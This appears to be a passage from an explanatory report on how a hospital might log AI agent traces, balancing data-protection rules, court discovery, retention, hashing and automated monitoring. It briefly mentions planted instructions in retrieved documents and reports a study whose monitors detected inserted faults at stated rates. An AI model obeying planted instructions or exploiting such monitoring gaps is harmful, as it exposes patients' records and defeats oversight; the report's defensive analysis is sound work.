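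A hospital can't treat this text as its supplier's responsibility. EDPS (2026), a notice from the European Data Protection Supervisor about its own staff's use of an AI service called GPT@EC, names the supervisor as the controller for this use, meaning the organisation answerable for personal data under European law. The notice covers the prompts staff write, the retrieval tools that add context to them, and the use of the answers.

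Detailed logs also record how employees work. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviewed 102 studies that used logs to observe how people used health-record systems. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, for example, used one hospital's access logs to study how paediatricians used the record system outside clinic hours. Prompts reveal more than clicks do. If a nurse asks the agent what a common drug is for, a manager could later read the question as evidence of incompetence, and nurses who expect this may stop asking such questions.

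### What do data protection regulators want?

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose, and its storage limitation principle restricts how long the organisation may keep data that identifies people. Neither principle prohibits a detailed log, but the hospital has to be able to explain why it needs each field and when it will delete it.

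CNIL (2021), France's data protection regulator, advises against copying the processed data into logs. It also recommends keeping logs for six months to a year, storing them separately from the main system, and limiting access to people who strictly need it. This advice wasn't written for agents. CNIL has since repeated the retention period in a recommendation on monitoring web traffic. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, that recommendation says employers who decrypt employees' web traffic should not keep the content of requests unless they detect something malicious. A cautious hospital might apply the same idea to prompts.

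Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, addresses agents directly in *Agentic artificial intelligence*, which calls logs a safeguard but warns that they can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of users. It recommends collecting only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry dates. But it also calls for records of the sources an agent consulted, the inputs and outputs of its reasoning steps, and the settings needed to repeat a decision.

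AEPD reconciles these aims partly by separating the logs. A component that serves several purposes, such as a language model, would record only where each request came from and what type it was. The text would go into a separate log for each purpose. The company running the hospital's model would keep no patient notes, and the hospital would log discharge summaries separately from, for example, appointment bookings. But the hospital could no longer check its own records against the company's copies, which is how Dai and colleagues were able to confirm their outside record of model calls.

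AEPD also says that people's rights to see, correct and erase their data extend to these logs. If patient B asks what the hospital holds about her, the hospital has to find her details in a run about patient A. This is much easier if the log identifies the patients in each context. If the log uses a hash chain to detect tampering, and each link covers a hash of the text instead of the text itself, the hospital can delete the text and the chain will still pass verification.

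The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs fits CNIL's range, but some common industry advice doesn't. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the applicable rules. A hospital in France would need a specific reason to keep them for seven years.

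### What could a court ask for?

Lawyers already use health-record logs. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that audit trails can be used in malpractice cases, for example to show whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later. An agent's trace would give lawyers more evidence. For example, the context log could show that the model had the record of A's penicillin allergy but left the allergy out of the letter.

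The same log could help the hospital if it showed that the record had never reached the agent, perhaps because another clinic failed to send it. A hospital can't know in advance which kind of case it will face.

The law firm Redgrave worries that a list of the files Copilot opened invites demands for the files themselves. This worry is more serious when the list is kept with the conversation, and Office 365 IT Pros found both in the compliance records that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes. A patient suing over A's letter could ask for the nurse's prompt, the agent's draft and the eight documents in its context. One of those documents is about B, and the hospital would have to argue for redacting it.

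Deleting traces on a fixed schedule reduces this exposure, but a hospital generally can't delete relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. It therefore needs a way to exempt a single run from deletion.

### Ways to keep less

The hospital could log a hash of each document instead of its text, and rely on the record system to keep every version. An investigator would fetch the version the agent received, hash it and check that the two hashes match. This works only if the old versions still exist. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reconstructed which messages were in a doctor's inbox when an alert arrived. Because the logs kept no snapshots of the inbox, this required going back through a year of messages.

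Hashes can also reveal information. If a test result can only be "positive" or "negative", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can check without a secret key. Yu and colleagues add that identical hashes can reveal that two runs contained the same text. They also note that sharing blocks between runs makes deletion harder, because removing B's document from one run leaves the block in place for the others.

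Redaction removes personal details before the software writes the log entry. AWS calls this the only reliable point to do it, because afterwards everyone who reads the log is handling personal data. For the discharge summary, deleting names could hide the mistake the hospital is looking for, because the investigator would see eight documents about an unnamed patient, with little to show that one concerned somebody else. Replacing each name with a consistent code avoids this, provided someone trustworthy holds the key. But a rare illness can still identify B without her name, and the altered context no longer exactly matches what the model received, which makes it less suitable for testing what the model used.

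Retention periods can differ by type of record. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs and 30 to 90 days for logs used to investigate incidents. The hospital could delete full traces after 90 days and keep identifiers for longer, but it would then lose the most detailed evidence about any mistake discovered later. Shah and Kathrotia make an exception for text that an agent has saved to its long-term memory, which they would keep for as long as the memory exists.

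Sealed storage keeps the full trace but encrypts it, and opening a run might require both a privacy officer and a security officer. The hospital should log each opening. Sealed storage preserves the most evidence, but nobody can use sealed traces for routine checks, and a court can still order the hospital to open them.

With sampling, the hospital would save full traces for only some runs. If it saves a share p of runs at random and a fault affects n of them, the chance of having at least one faulty run on file is:

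1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the hospital saves 5% of runs, it has a 5% chance of saving the run behind a single leak like A's letter. If a fault affects 59 letters, the chance of saving at least one of those runs is 95%. Sampling can therefore help engineers discover a common fault, but the hospital needs the identifiers from every run to know which patients to notify.

### Two of these options applied to the discharge summary

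Suppose the clinic complains four months after receiving A's letter. In the first version of the log, the hospital kept identifiers and hashes for every retrieval and every entry into context, and the record system kept all versions of its documents. In the second, the hospital deleted the full trace after 90 days and kept only the identifiers, and the record system has no old versions.

| Question | Hashes with saved versions | Identifiers left after 90 days |
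|---|---|---|
| Whose records did the agent fetch? | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Did C's document enter the context? | No | No |
| What did B's document contain that day? | The saved version shows this | Unknown if anyone has edited it since |
| Did a document contain a planted instruction? | Yes or no, for documents in the record system | Unknown if someone has removed it |
| Did the agent limit its search to A? | Unknown, unless the log kept the search request | Unknown |
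| Did the detail come from a note the agent had saved? | Unknown, unless the hospital also keeps versions of the agent's notes | Unknown |
| Can the investigator rerun the model on the same input? | Perhaps, after rebuilding the context from its parts | No |

Both versions let the hospital work out whom it may need to notify. The first also lets it explain fairly well what went wrong, without putting a second copy of anyone's notes in the log. Its main gap is that it omits the search request, which was never a document in the record system. The log could keep the text of the request, but a request such as "patient A kidney function" is itself medical information.

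### Who would read the log?

If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each entry and works seven hours a day, they can check 2,520 entries a day. The hospital would need about 10 to 50 full-time reviewers to read its retrieval log, and no hospital is likely to hire that many.

Organisations seldom publish how many access entries they examine, though the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed their mailbox-access records in detail. Researchers also limit how much log data they use. The study of paediatricians' hours used one month of logs, partly because larger sets take so much effort to collect and clean.

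The early view of Britain's data protection regulator is that organisations may need a separate software system to monitor agents' logs, interpret them and step in if necessary, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (*Agentic AI*, 2026).

The simplest such system would compare two identifiers and flag any entry where the request concerns one patient and the retrieved document concerns another. It would have flagged two of the discharge summary run's 12 retrievals, the ones about B and C, without reading any medical text. If one retrieval in 100 had this mismatch, the hospital would have 250 to 1,250 entries to check each day, which would take one person between 40 minutes and three and a half hours. The comparison wouldn't work for requests that properly involve many patients, such as a list of everyone due for a blood test.

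Better records can make automated review much more accurate. Shah and Kathrotia carried out 120 normal agent runs and 120 with inserted faults, such as a planted instruction or a reused approval.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 17% | 0% |
| Standard monitoring spans | 23% | 35% |
| Their records, checked by fixed rules | 92% | 0% |
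| Their records, with all checks | 98% | 0% |

At 2,500 requests a day, a 35% false alarm rate would produce about 875 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them. Even zero false alarms in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or some 60 a day. The test also favoured the researchers' design, because they inserted the kinds of fault that their records were meant to reveal, which didn't include confusing two patients. But these same records average only 524 bytes, and most of the improvement came from choosing the right fields, which exposes far less private information than saving all the text.

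A language model can look for problems that no fixed rule covers. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five systems that use models to analyse collections of agent traces. On average, an analysis cost $5 to $44 and took 15 to 48 minutes, depending on the system. One analysis a night would cost the hospital roughly $1,900 to $16,000 a year. These systems look for patterns across many runs, so they might detect that the agent often fetches the wrong patient's documents but miss a single leaked sentence.

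Having a model read every trace would catch more, but it would also cost more. If a trace averaged 50,000 tokens, the hospital's traces would total 125 million tokens a day. At the prices *Insights Generator* used, reading them would cost about $125 a day with a small Claude model and $625 with a large one, not counting the model's output. That is much cheaper than 10 reviewers. But the model would read thousands of patients' notes every day, so the hospital would have to log its access too.
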